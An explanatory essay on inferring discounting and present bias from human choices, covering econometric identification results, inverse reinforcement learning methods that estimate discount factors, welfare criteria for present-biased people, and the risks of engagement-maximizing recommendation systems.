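Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, instead assumed that the rewards are known and inferred the bias. Their drivers, also simulated, overlooked some of the objects on the road. From 125 recorded drives per driver, the method estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually pay attention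 to them, so their driving shows little sign of the bias. Present bias may be similarly hard to measure in decisions where giving in would have very bad consequences, because even a strongly biased person would usually resist.

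## Recovering the discount function itself from choices

A learner that knows someone's rewards can work out how they discount, but in IRL it has to infer rewards and discounting from the same choices. Economists have studied this problem for decades using dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, each option has a utility plus a random shock that the person sees and the researcher doesn't. Under the distribution of shocks that economists usually assume, the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values, as in the Boltzmann-rational model with α = 1.

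### Why any discount factor fits

John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that choices alone do not determine the discount factor in such a model. A two-period example shows why.

A café gives a slice of cake tomorrow to anyone whose loyalty card is full. Some customers are one stamp short and can get it by buying a coffee today. Of these, 62 percent buy the coffee, so the log odds of buying are about 0.5.

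Nothing happens after tomorrow, so tomorrow's choices involve no discounting. Customers with a full card claim the cake 63 percent of the time, which means claiming it is worth about 0.53 more than not claiming it. Having the option is worth more, ln(1 + e^0.53) = 1.0, because people claim the cake only when they feel like it. Customers without a full card get 0.

Let u be the utility of drinking the coffee, compared with 0 for walking past. Today's choices then tell the researcher only that

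u + γ × 1.0 = 0.5

If γ is 0.9, u is −0.4, so the customers dislike the coffee and buy it for the cake. If γ is 0, u is 0.5, and they like the coffee and ignore the cake. Every γ in between also fits their choices, and observing more customers of the same kind would not help determine γ.

The argument extends to longer problems. The researcher works backwards from the last period, at each step choosing the immediate utilities that match the observed odds, given the later periods already solved. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that this also works for sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounters. For any β and δ, exactly one set of utilities fits the data once the researcher fixes the utility of one reference action at 0.

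Many researchers therefore simply pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, according to *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020).

### A variable that changes only the future

Suppose other customers need two more stamps, so a coffee today will not get them the cake. They buy coffee 45 percent of the time, which gives log odds of −0.2. If they like coffee as much as the first group, u is −0.2 for everyone, and γ must be 0.7.

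Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. The number of stamps affects future rewards, but the researcher assumes it does not affect today's utility. Abbring and Daljord describe a study that relies on the same idea in a petrol station's reward programme, where drivers bought more often as they neared a reward. They also describe an American drug insurance scheme in which patients paid 25 percent of further costs until their yearly total reached $2,510, and then all costs until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after passing $2,510, while one who looks ahead starts earlier.

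The restriction may be false. Customers with nearly full cards may have more stamps because they like coffee more. In that case, part of the difference between 62 and 45 percent reflects taste, and 0.7 is too high. Data can sometimes show that a restriction is false. If the customers who needed two stamps had bought more coffee than those who needed one, only a negative γ would fit.

Even when an exclusion restriction is true, more than one discount factor γ may fit the data. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 at the next step and a loss of 0.8 at the step after. These raise the log odds of choosing the action by γ − 0.8γ², which is 0.3 at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.75. Abbring and Daljord construct a three-state example in which 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. They prove that only finitely many values below any bound less than 1 can fit, provided the data show some response to the future or meet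 a condition under which even a very impatient person would respond.

They also show when a single value of γ remains, for example when some action wipes out the effect of the past. In Rust's study of when a manager replaces bus engines, a new engine resets the mileage to zero, so the future after a replacement doesn't depend on the old mileage. The equation for γ is then linear and has at most one solution, as in the café.

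All of this depends on the assumed distribution of the shocks, which is used to convert a choice probability of 62 percent into a value difference of 0.5. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that, with almost no restriction on this distribution, every discount factor between 0 and 1 again fits the observed choices. An IRL method that estimates γ from a Boltzmann-rational model relies on the same kind of assumption.

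### Separating present bias from ordinary discounting

A quasi-hyperbolic customer gives tomorrow's cake the weight βδ, so the café data determine only the product, βδ = 0.7. The researcher needs choices with a longer delay to separate β from δ. Suppose a third group of customers can claim their cake in two days. They buy coffee 61.4 percent of the time, which implies that βδ² is about 0.665. Dividing by 0.7 gives δ = 0.95, so β is about 0.74.

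The calculation is very sensitive to error. The table shows what the researcher would conclude from slightly different behaviour in the third group.

| Share of third group buying | βδ² | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.6% | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 61.4% | 0.665 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 62.2% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

With 3,700 customers in that group, sampling error alone would typically be about 0.8 percentage points, the difference between one row and the next.

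*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* reports the same problem in simulations of a three-period model. The product βδ is easy to estimate precisely, but β and δ are hard to separate because they enter the equations almost interchangeably. The paper was also meant to show this with data on margarine purchases, but it omits those results because the data had not been cleared for publication. It recommends looking directly for preference reversals or for people's willingness to restrict their own later choices.

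A system that removes someone's present bias and plans at δ would need the two numbers separately.

### The mammography study and its critics

The best-known attempt to estimate present bias in this way is Fang and Wang's *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (working paper 2010, journal version 2015), which studies why women have fewer mammograms than doctors recommend. Their model allows for partial naivety, so it has three discounting parameters: δ, the woman's actual β, and the β she expects to have in future. They found evidence of both present bias and naivety.

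They also claimed that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost every data set the model could generate would determine all its parameters. Many later papers cited this claim, but Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”* that the proof does not support it.

The restrictions give the model more equations than unknowns, so almost certainly no parameters would fit choice probabilities picked at random. The data sets that the model can generate are therefore a vanishingly small part of all conceivable data sets. The theorem behind the proof applies to "almost all" conceivable data sets, and the exceptions can be exactly those that the model generates.

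Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with a model in which three measurements all equal the sum of two unknown numbers. The model has more equations than unknowns and meets the theorem's conditions, but a researcher can learn only the sum, no matter how many people they observe.

They call the claim void rather than false. Their criticism shows that the proof does not rule out quite different parameters fitting equally well, but it does not show that the mammography estimates are wrong. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests that the model may be identified after all. It shows that two exclusion restrictions usually leave finitely many pairs of β and δ for sophisticated people, although the method does not readily extend to naive ones.

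Other work infers discounting from how choices change as a final date approaches. If each action gives the same immediate utility every week, any change in behaviour near the end must come from having less future left. The time left then serves the same purpose as the stamps on the loyalty card. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) shows that changes in choice probabilities over time can determine β, δ and the utilities of a sophisticated person. *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao, 2023) proves identification results for both sophisticated and naive people when one action ends the problem. These results do not require fixing the utility of a reference action, and for sophisticated people they do not require observing the final period.

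### Procrastination or waiting for a better day

People who put a task off until its deadline may be present-biased, but they may also be waiting because tomorrow might be a better day for it.

Suppose Ben, who has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, must do a task today or tomorrow. The effort it takes varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Tomorrow's expected effort is 0.5, which he counts as 0.25, so he does the task today only if today's effort is below 0.25, which happens 25 percent of the time.

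Clara has no present bias. Her cost is 0 on a quarter of days and 2/3 on the others, so it also averages 0.5. She does the task today if the cost is below 0.5, which again happens 25 percent of the time. An observer who sees only when each person finishes the task can't tell them apart.

Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove a general version. They assume that the net benefit of the task comes from the same distribution every day, and that the researcher knows the exact probability of finishing on each day. For every quasi-hyperbolic person, the probability of finishing on a given day, if they have not finished yet, never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, if the person is sophisticated or fully naive, any such pattern fits any β and δ for some distribution of benefits, so the researcher cannot identify β even if they already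 know δ.

Researchers can estimate β by assuming a particular distribution of payoffs, but the estimate depends on which one they choose. Heidhues and Strack simulate a person with no present bias whose payoffs follow a uniform distribution. They then fit models that wrongly assume a normal, log-normal, extreme value or logistic distribution, giving each the correct δ, mean and variance. The estimates of β range from 0.561 to 0.819, although the true value is 1. Some of the wrong models fit so closely that a researcher with limited data would be unlikely to notice that the assumed distribution was wrong.

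The papers that use a final date avoid this negative result only by assuming more about the shocks or observing richer choices. Heidhues and Strack consider data on how much the person would pay each day to keep the chance of doing the task later. In their example, five days of such data provide almost no useful information about β, but 20 days determine it closely if δ is known to be 1.

### Estimating γ together with the reward

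Machine-learning researchers have usually approached the problem by adding γ to the quantities that an IRL algorithm adjusts. Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, do this with maximum entropy IRL. In their model, the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + ...)

where the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its known features. The objective is to find the weights and the γ that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The algorithm works as follows:

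1. Start with random weights and a random γ between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate how often the current model would visit each state at each step.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the discounted features of the demonstrated paths and those the model expects.
4. Adjust γ in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable, with a penalty to keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

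Giwa and Lee tested it on simulated demonstrators in a 5 × 5 grid, a mountain-car task with 400 states, and a grid of 121 states with coloured objects. In the small grid, the estimated γ was generally within 0.02 of the true value when few states had rewards, and within 0.03 when many did. In one case with a true value of 0.8, increasing the number of demonstrations from 150 to 240 improved the estimate from 0.79 to 0.80. In the coloured grid, the error was at most 0.02.

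These errors are surprisingly small, because the demonstrators followed optimal policies, and an optimal policy usually stays the same over a range of discount factors. For example, someone who always prefers a reward of 1.5 at the next step to a reward of 1 now could have any γ above 0.67. Agents with γ = 0.80 and γ = 0.79 will often produce identical demonstrations, so the choices alone cannot explain such precision.

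Some of the information about γ may come from how the model treats noise. Under the formula, as with the noisy resolute planner, choices become more random over time at a rate set by γ. Real demonstrators may not behave this way, and the optimal demonstrators in the experiment did not.

Giwa and Lee warn that different combinations of rewards and γ can make the same demonstrations equally probable. They suggest looking for sparse rewards, meaning rewards that are zero in most states, but this helps only if the demonstrator's rewards are sparse. They report only a few of their results, so it is hard to judge how reliably the method works.

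### A discount function of any shape

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), Matthias Schultheis, Constantin Rothkopf and Heinz Koeppl propose a method for more general discount functions. They work in continuous time, where the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation replaces the Bellman update. For a given discount function, a neural network approximates the solution of this equation, which gives the optimal behaviour. They then look for properties of the discount function that explain observed decisions, and test the approach on two simulated problems.

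Their theory covers discounting that comes from uncertainty about when a task will end. If the probability that the task is still going after time t is 1/(1 + kt), the agent discounts hyperbolically at the start. But the risk of ending, k/(1 + kt), falls over time, so the agent becomes more patient as the task continues and never has a reason to abandon its plan. A hyperbolic curve recovered under this interpretation is therefore closer to describing a resolute planner than a person who joins a gym and then goes home instead of exercising.

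### Demonstrators with different horizons

Two people who want the same things but discount differently can together reveal more about what they want than either does alone. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that, under suitable conditions on the environment, the behavior of two noisy experts determines their shared reward function up to a constant if their discount factors are known and different.

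In the gym example, going home is worth 0, and exercising gives an immediate reward e and a benefit b one step later. A member with γ = 0.9 values exercising at 11, and one with γ = 0.5 values it at −1. The difference of 12 must equal (0.9 − 0.5)b, so b is 30 and e is −16. The second member helps because potential shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged at one discount factor changes it at the other.

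The two discount factors need to be far apart. If they were 0.95 and 0.94, the learner would divide the difference in value by 0.01, which would multiply any error in that difference by 100.

The learner also has to know both discount factors. Otherwise, any two different discount factors fit the two gym members. For example, 0.8 and 0.4 give an e of −13 and a b of 30, while 0.99 and 0.9 give an e of −121 and a b of about 133.

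In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) try to infer the discount factors as well. They assume that several experts share one reward function, and present one algorithm for experts who always act optimally and another for noisy ones.

For optimal experts, they extend linear programming IRL, which looks for rewards that make the demonstrated actions better by a large margin. Simply adding up the margins can give two experts the same discount factor, although they behave differently. The algorithm avoids this as follows:

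1. Propose a discount factor for each expert.
2. Find the states where some shared reward function can make the expert's action strictly better than an alternative.
3. Find the reward function that makes the smallest margin in those states as large as possible, with a penalty on large rewards.
4. Use the results so far to choose more promising discount factors, and repeat.

For noisy experts, the objective is to find the most random policies that visit the same features, on average, as the experts do. The algorithm again proposes discount factors and looks for a shared reward function. It scores each proposal by how random the resulting policies are, but gives it a poor score if they do not match the experts' features closely enough. Both algorithms use Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from earlier scores which discount factors are worth trying next.

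Yao and colleagues tested the algorithms on three small tasks, each with three simulated experts. In the first, experts trade the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. In the second, they choose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away, and in the third they can risk falling off a cliff. The table gives the results for noisy experts.

| Task | True discount factors | Estimated discount factors |
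|---|---|---|
| Size against chance | 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| Near or far reward | 0 or 0.10, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0, 0.20, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

(The paper gives the lowest discount factor in the second task as 0 in one place and 0.1 in another.)

The algorithm ranked the experts correctly from least to most patient, but some estimates were far off. Mistaking a discount factor of 0.50 for 0.82 raises the effective horizon from 2 steps to more than 5. The algorithm for optimal experts also ranked the experts correctly, but at least four of its nine estimates lay outside the range of discount factors that would produce the expert's behaviour under the true rewards.

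The experts' policies contain enough information to avoid these errors. For noisy experts, Yao and colleagues checked every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and in each task only the true combination allowed a shared reward function to fit all three experts exactly. But the algorithm accepts approximate matches, which lets in other combinations. Among these it favors more random policies, and a policy's total discounted randomness increases with γ. This probably explains why none of the estimates in the table is too low.

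The inferred rewards were better than the inferred discount factors. Yao and colleagues used the inferred rewards to plan in 100 random variations of each task, with random discount factors. The average loss was at most 4 percent of the achievable value, except for the noisy algorithm in the first task, where it was 21 percent.

Adding a third expert made a large difference. With only two experts in the first task, every pair of different discount factors on the grid had a reward function that fitted both experts perfectly. About 40 percent of these reward functions lost more than half of the achievable value in new tasks.

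The assumption of a shared reward function is hard to justify for human demonstrators. Yao and colleagues mention doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. A quicker doctor may care more about immediate results, but may also worry more about the harm that ventilators do. If so, the algorithm would treat a difference in values as a difference in patience. The algorithm also gives each expert a constant discount factor, so it cannot represent present bias.

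### How present-biased people are

If a learner cannot estimate discounting reliably from its own data, it can use estimates from experiments designed to measure it. In 2021, Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang combined 81 estimates of β from 62 papers. The average was 0.82 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90) and 0.66 for other rewards (0.51 to 0.85). Studies that find strong present bias seem more likely to be published, and correcting for this raised the overall average to 0.87.

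Another meta-analysis from the same year, by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer, covers 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in which people divide a budget between earlier and later dates. It also found present bias on average and large differences between studies. The type of reward was the main source of these differences, though it mattered less after a correction for selective reporting.

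In a 2015 experiment, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger estimated β at about 0.97 for money and 0.89 for tedious work. One likely reason for the gap is that people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, whereas work is unpleasant while they do it. Most IRL demonstrators reveal their preferences through actions rather than choices between payments, so the estimate for work is probably more relevant to them.

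Estimates from everyday behaviour depend heavily on the rest of the model. In 2007, David Laibson, Andrea Repetto and Jeremy Tobacman fitted a model of saving to data on Americans' retirement wealth and credit card debt. Their main estimates were a short-term discount rate of 40 percent a year and a long-term rate of 4.3 percent, which imply a β of about 0.70. When they also estimated people's risk aversion, the rates fell to 15 and 3.8 percent, and β rose to about 0.89.

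A reasonable range for an average person's β is therefore 0.65 to 0.95. A learner with no better information should try several values in this range and check whether its conclusions change.

### What a default of 0.99 implies

Reinforcement learning researchers usually set γ to at least 0.9, as Giwa and Lee note, and 0.99 is a common choice. Whether this is close to human discounting depends on the length of a step, which papers often choose for convenience. In the highway recordings that Kim and colleagues used, a step lasts 0.2 seconds. At γ = 0.99, a reward would lose half its weight with every 14 seconds of delay. If each step lasted a year, halving would take 69 years.

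The table compares γ = 0.99 with an illustrative person who has β = 0.82 and a long-run discount factor of 0.95 a year.

| Delay | Person's weight | 0.99 per day | 0.99 per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.82 | 0.99 | – |
| 1 month | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 1 year | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| 10 years | 0.49 | almost 0 | 0.30 |

With daily steps, the default discounts too little for delays under about 20 days and too much for longer ones. If the learner knows an action's immediate negative reward and infers the later benefit from how often the person takes the action, it would underestimate a benefit that arrives tomorrow by 17 percent and overestimate one that arrives in a year by a factor of about 30. No other constant γ would be right at both delays. Monthly steps give much smaller errors over a year, although the learner would still underestimate a benefit one month away by about 18 percent.

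The discount factor depends on the step length. To keep the same discounting when switching from monthly to daily steps, the learner has to replace γ with its 30th root, which turns 0.99 into about 0.9997. For hyperbolic discounting, it has to divide the constant k by 30.

The present-bias parameter β does not change in this way, because it applies only once, however many steps the delay contains. But the step length determines what counts as immediate. With monthly steps, the model treats a reward later this month as immediate, so it cannot represent someone who is tempted only by what they can have today. With steps of a fifth of a second, it applies the full β discount to a reward one step away, which is also implausible. An estimate of β made with one step length may therefore be wrong for another.

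The hyperbolic demonstrators in many simulations have k = 1 per step. If a step is a day, they give tomorrow's reward a weight of 0.5 and next year's less than 0.003. Thaler's median answers imply much shallower discounting, with k between about 0.002 and 0.011 per day. Such simulations show how present bias can mislead a learner, but they probably exaggerate how often this happens with human demonstrators.

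## Which of the demonstrator's preferences should count

Suppose a system has good estimates of someone's rewards and of their present bias. Before it can help them, its builder has to decide whether the bias is an error to correct or part of what the person wants.

Evans and colleagues describe a smoker who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Suppose each cigarette brings pleasure worth 3 now and harm worth 4 much later, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. When the smoker has a cigarette in hand, smoking it is worth 3 − 4/2 = 1, so they smoke. The evening before, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so smoking tomorrow's cigarette is worth (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5 and they resolve not to. The gym member has the same conflict. From the viewpoint of the start, exercising after joining is worth 2 more than going home, but when the time comes it is worth 1 less.

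Observing more of their choices would show more exactly how strong the conflict is, but not which side the system should take.

### Removing the present bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge a present-biased person's welfare by their long-run preferences, which means setting β to 1 and discounting only by δ. Each cigarette is then worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the smoker should quit. The gym member's hyperbolic curve has no β to remove, so someone has to choose a constant discount factor γ instead. Joining and exercising is the best plan at any γ above about 0.59.

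One argument for this view is that the present-biased preference is isolated. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the smoker thinks Thursday's cigarette is not worth its harm, and thinks otherwise only on Thursday. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, mention another argument, that choosing in advance does not trigger the psychological processes behind lapses of self-control.

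They also give the opposing argument, that people may appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly from a distance. On Monday, the smoker may underestimate how much relief Thursday's cigarette will bring. Asking the smoker on Monday which preference should win does not settle the matter, because that answer is also given from a distance.

One of Bernheim and Rangel's results partly supports the long-run view, although they do not adopt it. They suggest counting only choices in which a person commits to a whole plan at a single moment, since a series of separate choices does not reflect one coherent perspective. For ordinary saving and spending, the best plan is then the one the person would choose at the start. β reduces the weight of all later periods equally, so this plan divides spending among those periods as the long-run view would. Only the first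 period gets extra weight, which makes little difference if it is short.

Under the same rule, the smoker should smoke the cigarette already in their hand and never smoke another. A system that redid the calculation every day would recommend each time that they smoke one more cigarette and then quit.

### Counting only choices that never conflict

Another approach gives every moment's self a claim. Economists often treat these selves like separate people and call one option better than another only if all of them agree. Bernheim and Rangel propose a related criterion that does not assume several selves. Option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whenever they make the choice. (The two criteria can differ for quasi-hyperbolic discounters.)

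An earlier paper, *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007), states the premise that it is better to give people what they would choose for themselves than what someone else would choose for them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion never produces a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. They also prove that no other criterion can settle more comparisons without overruling some choice.

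Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not settle the smoker's case. With a pleasure of 3 and β = 0.5, the smoker would smoke at the time if the harm were below 6, but would plan to smoke only if it were below 3. The actual harm of 4 is in between, so the criterion ranks neither choice above the other. If β were 0.9, it would leave them unranked only for harms between 3 and about 3.3. Bernheim and Rangel show more generally that their criterion approaches ordinary welfare analysis as inconsistencies become small.

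The criterion also does not settle whether a gym member should exercise or go home, but it can show that buying the unused membership was a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard choices that people make while misperceiving their options, for example by wrongly forecasting the consequences. A naive planner pays the fee believing they will exercise. If they knew they would go home, they would compare a loss of 1 from joining with 0 from never joining, and keep their money.

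A critic can reply that a criterion that doesn't settle the smoker's case is of little use, since the smoker is exactly the kind of person who needs help. Leaving the case unsettled also favours smoking in practice, because the self with the cigarette in hand makes the final choice.

Bernheim and Rangel use evidence other than behaviour to decide which choices count. In their work on addiction, they cite neuroscience findings that repeated drug use disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards when it encounters cues associated with the drug. They conclude that choices made around these cues rest on faulty information, and that welfare judgements should follow choices made away from them, such as commitments made in advance. If the same is true of cigarettes, their view implies that the smoker should quit.

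They compare such choices to those of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. But the strength of this answer depends on the evidence for a malfunction, and it is harder to argue that a tired gym member has misperceived anything.

### When steep discounting is reasonable

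Steep early discounting may also be a sensible response to risk. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) notes that a promised reward may never arrive. If the reward disappears at a constant hazard rate λ, the probability that it lasts until time t is e^(−λt). Someone who knows λ and cares only about the expected reward should then discount exponentially.

Now suppose that they do not know λ, and that their beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The probability that the reward lasts until t is then the average over all possible hazard rates:

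∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic discount function, where k is the expected hazard rate at the start. The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a month is probably one of the safer ones, so each further month adds less risk. Schultheis and colleagues give a more general version, in which beliefs about the hazard rate follow a gamma distribution and the discount function is a hyperbola raised to a power.

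*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that this theory does not allow for a dislike of waiting in itself. Consistent with the theory, people discount more steeply when the reward comes from a fictional character who seems untrustworthy, according to the review *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*.

Distrust explains Thaler's results less well. His subjects wanted 60 dollars in a year to match 15 now, but only 4,000 in a year to match 3,000 now. If distrust were the only reason, they would have to believe that the 60 dollars had a 25 percent chance of arriving and the 4,000 a 75 percent chance. They had no obvious reason to trust the larger promise more.

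More seriously, this kind of uncertainty gives no reason to abandon a plan, as with the agents Schultheis and colleagues model. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) argue in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that the person should become more patient the longer the reward goes without disappearing.

The choice between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31 days shows this. With k = 1, the person plans at the start to wait for the 110. If both offers still stand on day 30, the expected hazard rate has fallen from 1 to 1/31. The 110 dollars then have a 31/32 chance of lasting one more day, so they are worth 106.6 dollars and the person still waits. The ratio of the two offers' values stays the same as long as both survive.

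Uncertainty about the hazard rate can therefore justify treating two offers differently on the same day, as people did in the laboratory studies, but not reversing a choice as the date approaches. After joining, a gym member who reasoned this way would value exercising at −16 + 30 × 2/3 = 4, and would exercise. A smoker who expects to die young from other causes has a reason to care less about distant harm, but no reason to plan every evening to quit and then change their mind.

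Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that a different uncertainty, about when rewards arrive, can make reversals reasonable. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due to ripen on day 4, while the blackberries are worth 13 and due on day 10. Each fruit has a 9 percent chance of ripening early on each day before it is due, and crows may eat it first, at a hazard rate of 0.1 a day.

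At the start, the blackberries are worth 7.9 and the raspberries 7.3, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened by just before the raspberries are due, much of the blackberries' chance of ripening early has passed. The blackberries are then worth 9.4 and the raspberries 10, so the bird does better to switch.

Dasgupta and Maskin propose that evolution gave animals urges that suit typical cases, where the timing of rewards is uncertain. The urges mislead when the timing is fixed, as it was in experiments where pigeons chose between a small early meal and a larger later one. Many pigeons first chose the larger meal and then switched to the smaller one. With practice, a large fraction of these pigeons learned to peck a key that removed the chance to switch.

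This defence does not seem to cover the smoker or the gym member, because neither has been waiting for something that might have come early but did not. On this account, their urges are mistakes, and they would do well to commit themselves in advance, as the pigeons did.

### What an assistant would do

The table shows how a system might apply each view.

| View | What the system optimises | For the smoker | For the gym member |
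|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run preferences | Rewards discounted by δ alone | Keeps cigarettes away, even if the smoker objects at the time | Presses them to exercise |
| Choices that never conflict | Nothing beyond avoiding options that informed people always reject | Leaves the decision to them, unless evidence discredits choices made near cigarettes | Warns them before they buy that they may not go |
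| Uncertain hazard | Expected rewards, with updated chances of arrival | Corrects wrong beliefs about the risk of harm | Helps them keep their original plan |

The long-run view risks paternalism when the system mistakes a taste for a bias. Consider a contented smoker with no present bias, for whom a cigarette brings a pleasure of 5 and a harm of 4. At the time of smoking, the cigarette is worth 1 to them, the same as to the smoker who wishes to quit, so with the same α the two smoke equally often. Judged by long-run preferences, taking a cigarette away leaves the smoker who wishes to quit better off by 1 and the contented smoker worse off by 1. If the system cannot tell them apart, taking cigarettes away helps on average only if more than half of such smokers wish to quit.

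The system could instead offer each evening to lock the packet away until the next night. The contented smoker would refuse, while a sophisticated smoker who wishes to quit would accept. A naive one might see no need for the lock, because they expect to resist anyway. This offer respects the person's choice, but it still lets their evening preferences constrain them the next day, when their preferences may differ.

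A system that treats all steep discounting as bias could also give bad advice to people whose distrust is justified. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* reports that people with lower incomes discount more steeply, even after controlling for education, and that experimental participants discounted more after losing income. If promises to poorer people fail more often, a system that planned with δ alone might tell them to wait for money that never comes. It would do better to estimate how often such promises fail and include that risk in its transition probabilities. It would then have to explain only the impatience that this risk doesn't account for.

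The opposite mistake is to indulge every temptation because the person chose it. A system that learns from a smoker's behaviour near cigarettes and ignores present bias would indulge the smoker's temptation by default. Correcting this mistake requires knowing the person's rewards as well as accounting for present bias, but a present-biased person's behaviour often does not determine which plan would be best for them at another discount factor.

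### When engagement misleads a recommendation system

Designers of recommendation systems face this choice at a large scale, because the systems learn what to show from what users click, watch and scroll through. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

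In the model, each user has a considered side and an impulsive side. The considered side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Every item takes time worth W, whether or not the user still enjoys it. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, which moves on to the next one without stopping to think. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

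On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and then watches another p/(1 − p) that they do not want. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If a visit would have negative net value, the user's considered side foresees this and the user stays away. The table shows the results for v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5 as the content becomes more moreish.

| p | Average session | Net value to the user |
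|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 items | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 items | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 items | 0 |
| 0.9 | User stays away | 0 |

A platform that maximises session length chooses p = 0.8, where users gain nothing. Past that point, they suddenly quit, although the engagement data had been improving.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. A platform with p = 0 and q = 0.8 and one with p = 0.75 and q = 0.5 both have an average session of five items. The net value of that session is 10 on the first platform and 1 on the second, so session length alone is not enough to distinguish them.

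Removing everything moreish can be a mistake too, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose the value of an item is 3 + 2p, with q = 0.5 again. The user's net value is 4 at p = 0 but 5 at p = 0.5, even though they watch one unwanted item per session at p = 0.5. Session length is greatest at about p = 0.88, where the net value is again zero.

Engagement is a reasonable guide if no content is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. For example, suppose p is never above 0.1, the value of an item is always within 0.1 of 3, and the best content for users would give sessions of two items. A bound that Kleinberg and colleagues prove then implies that maximising engagement leaves users worse off by at most about 0.74 per session.

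The same features determine whether reminders to take a break help. Suppose a fifth of the items on the platform with p = 0.75 and q = 0.5 are breaks, which have no value or moreishness and leave the user wanting to continue with probability 0.9. The average session falls from five items to 3.9, and its net value rises from 1 to 1.8. If p is 0.1 instead, the same breaks lower the net value from 3.9 to 3.2.

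These results depend on Kleinberg and colleagues' normative assumption that a person's real preferences are those of their considered side, which is much like the assumption behind the long-run view. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, a user who plans to stop after two items and then watches five has made conflicting choices, so the platform could not simply assume that the plan was right.

The model also assumes that users foresee how long they will stay. A naive user would still open the app at p = 0.9, expecting a gain of 4, and would lose 5 on average. The platform's data would show sessions of 11 items and no drop in visits that could reveal the problem.

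The model is theoretical, and its numbers here are illustrative. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier. These experiments suggest that time spent on social media can overstate how much people benefit from it, but they do not show that impulsive use is the cause.

### What asking users adds

A survey after each session can distinguish platforms that look the same in engagement data. Suppose users report their net value accurately in the example where both platforms' sessions average five items. With p = 0 and q = 0.8, reported value rises by 2 with every item. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, it rises from 2 after one item to 2.2 after three, then falls to −1.5 after ten. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that reported value eventually falls with session length whenever p is greater than q. A platform that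 finds this pattern could conclude that its content is valuable but too moreish.

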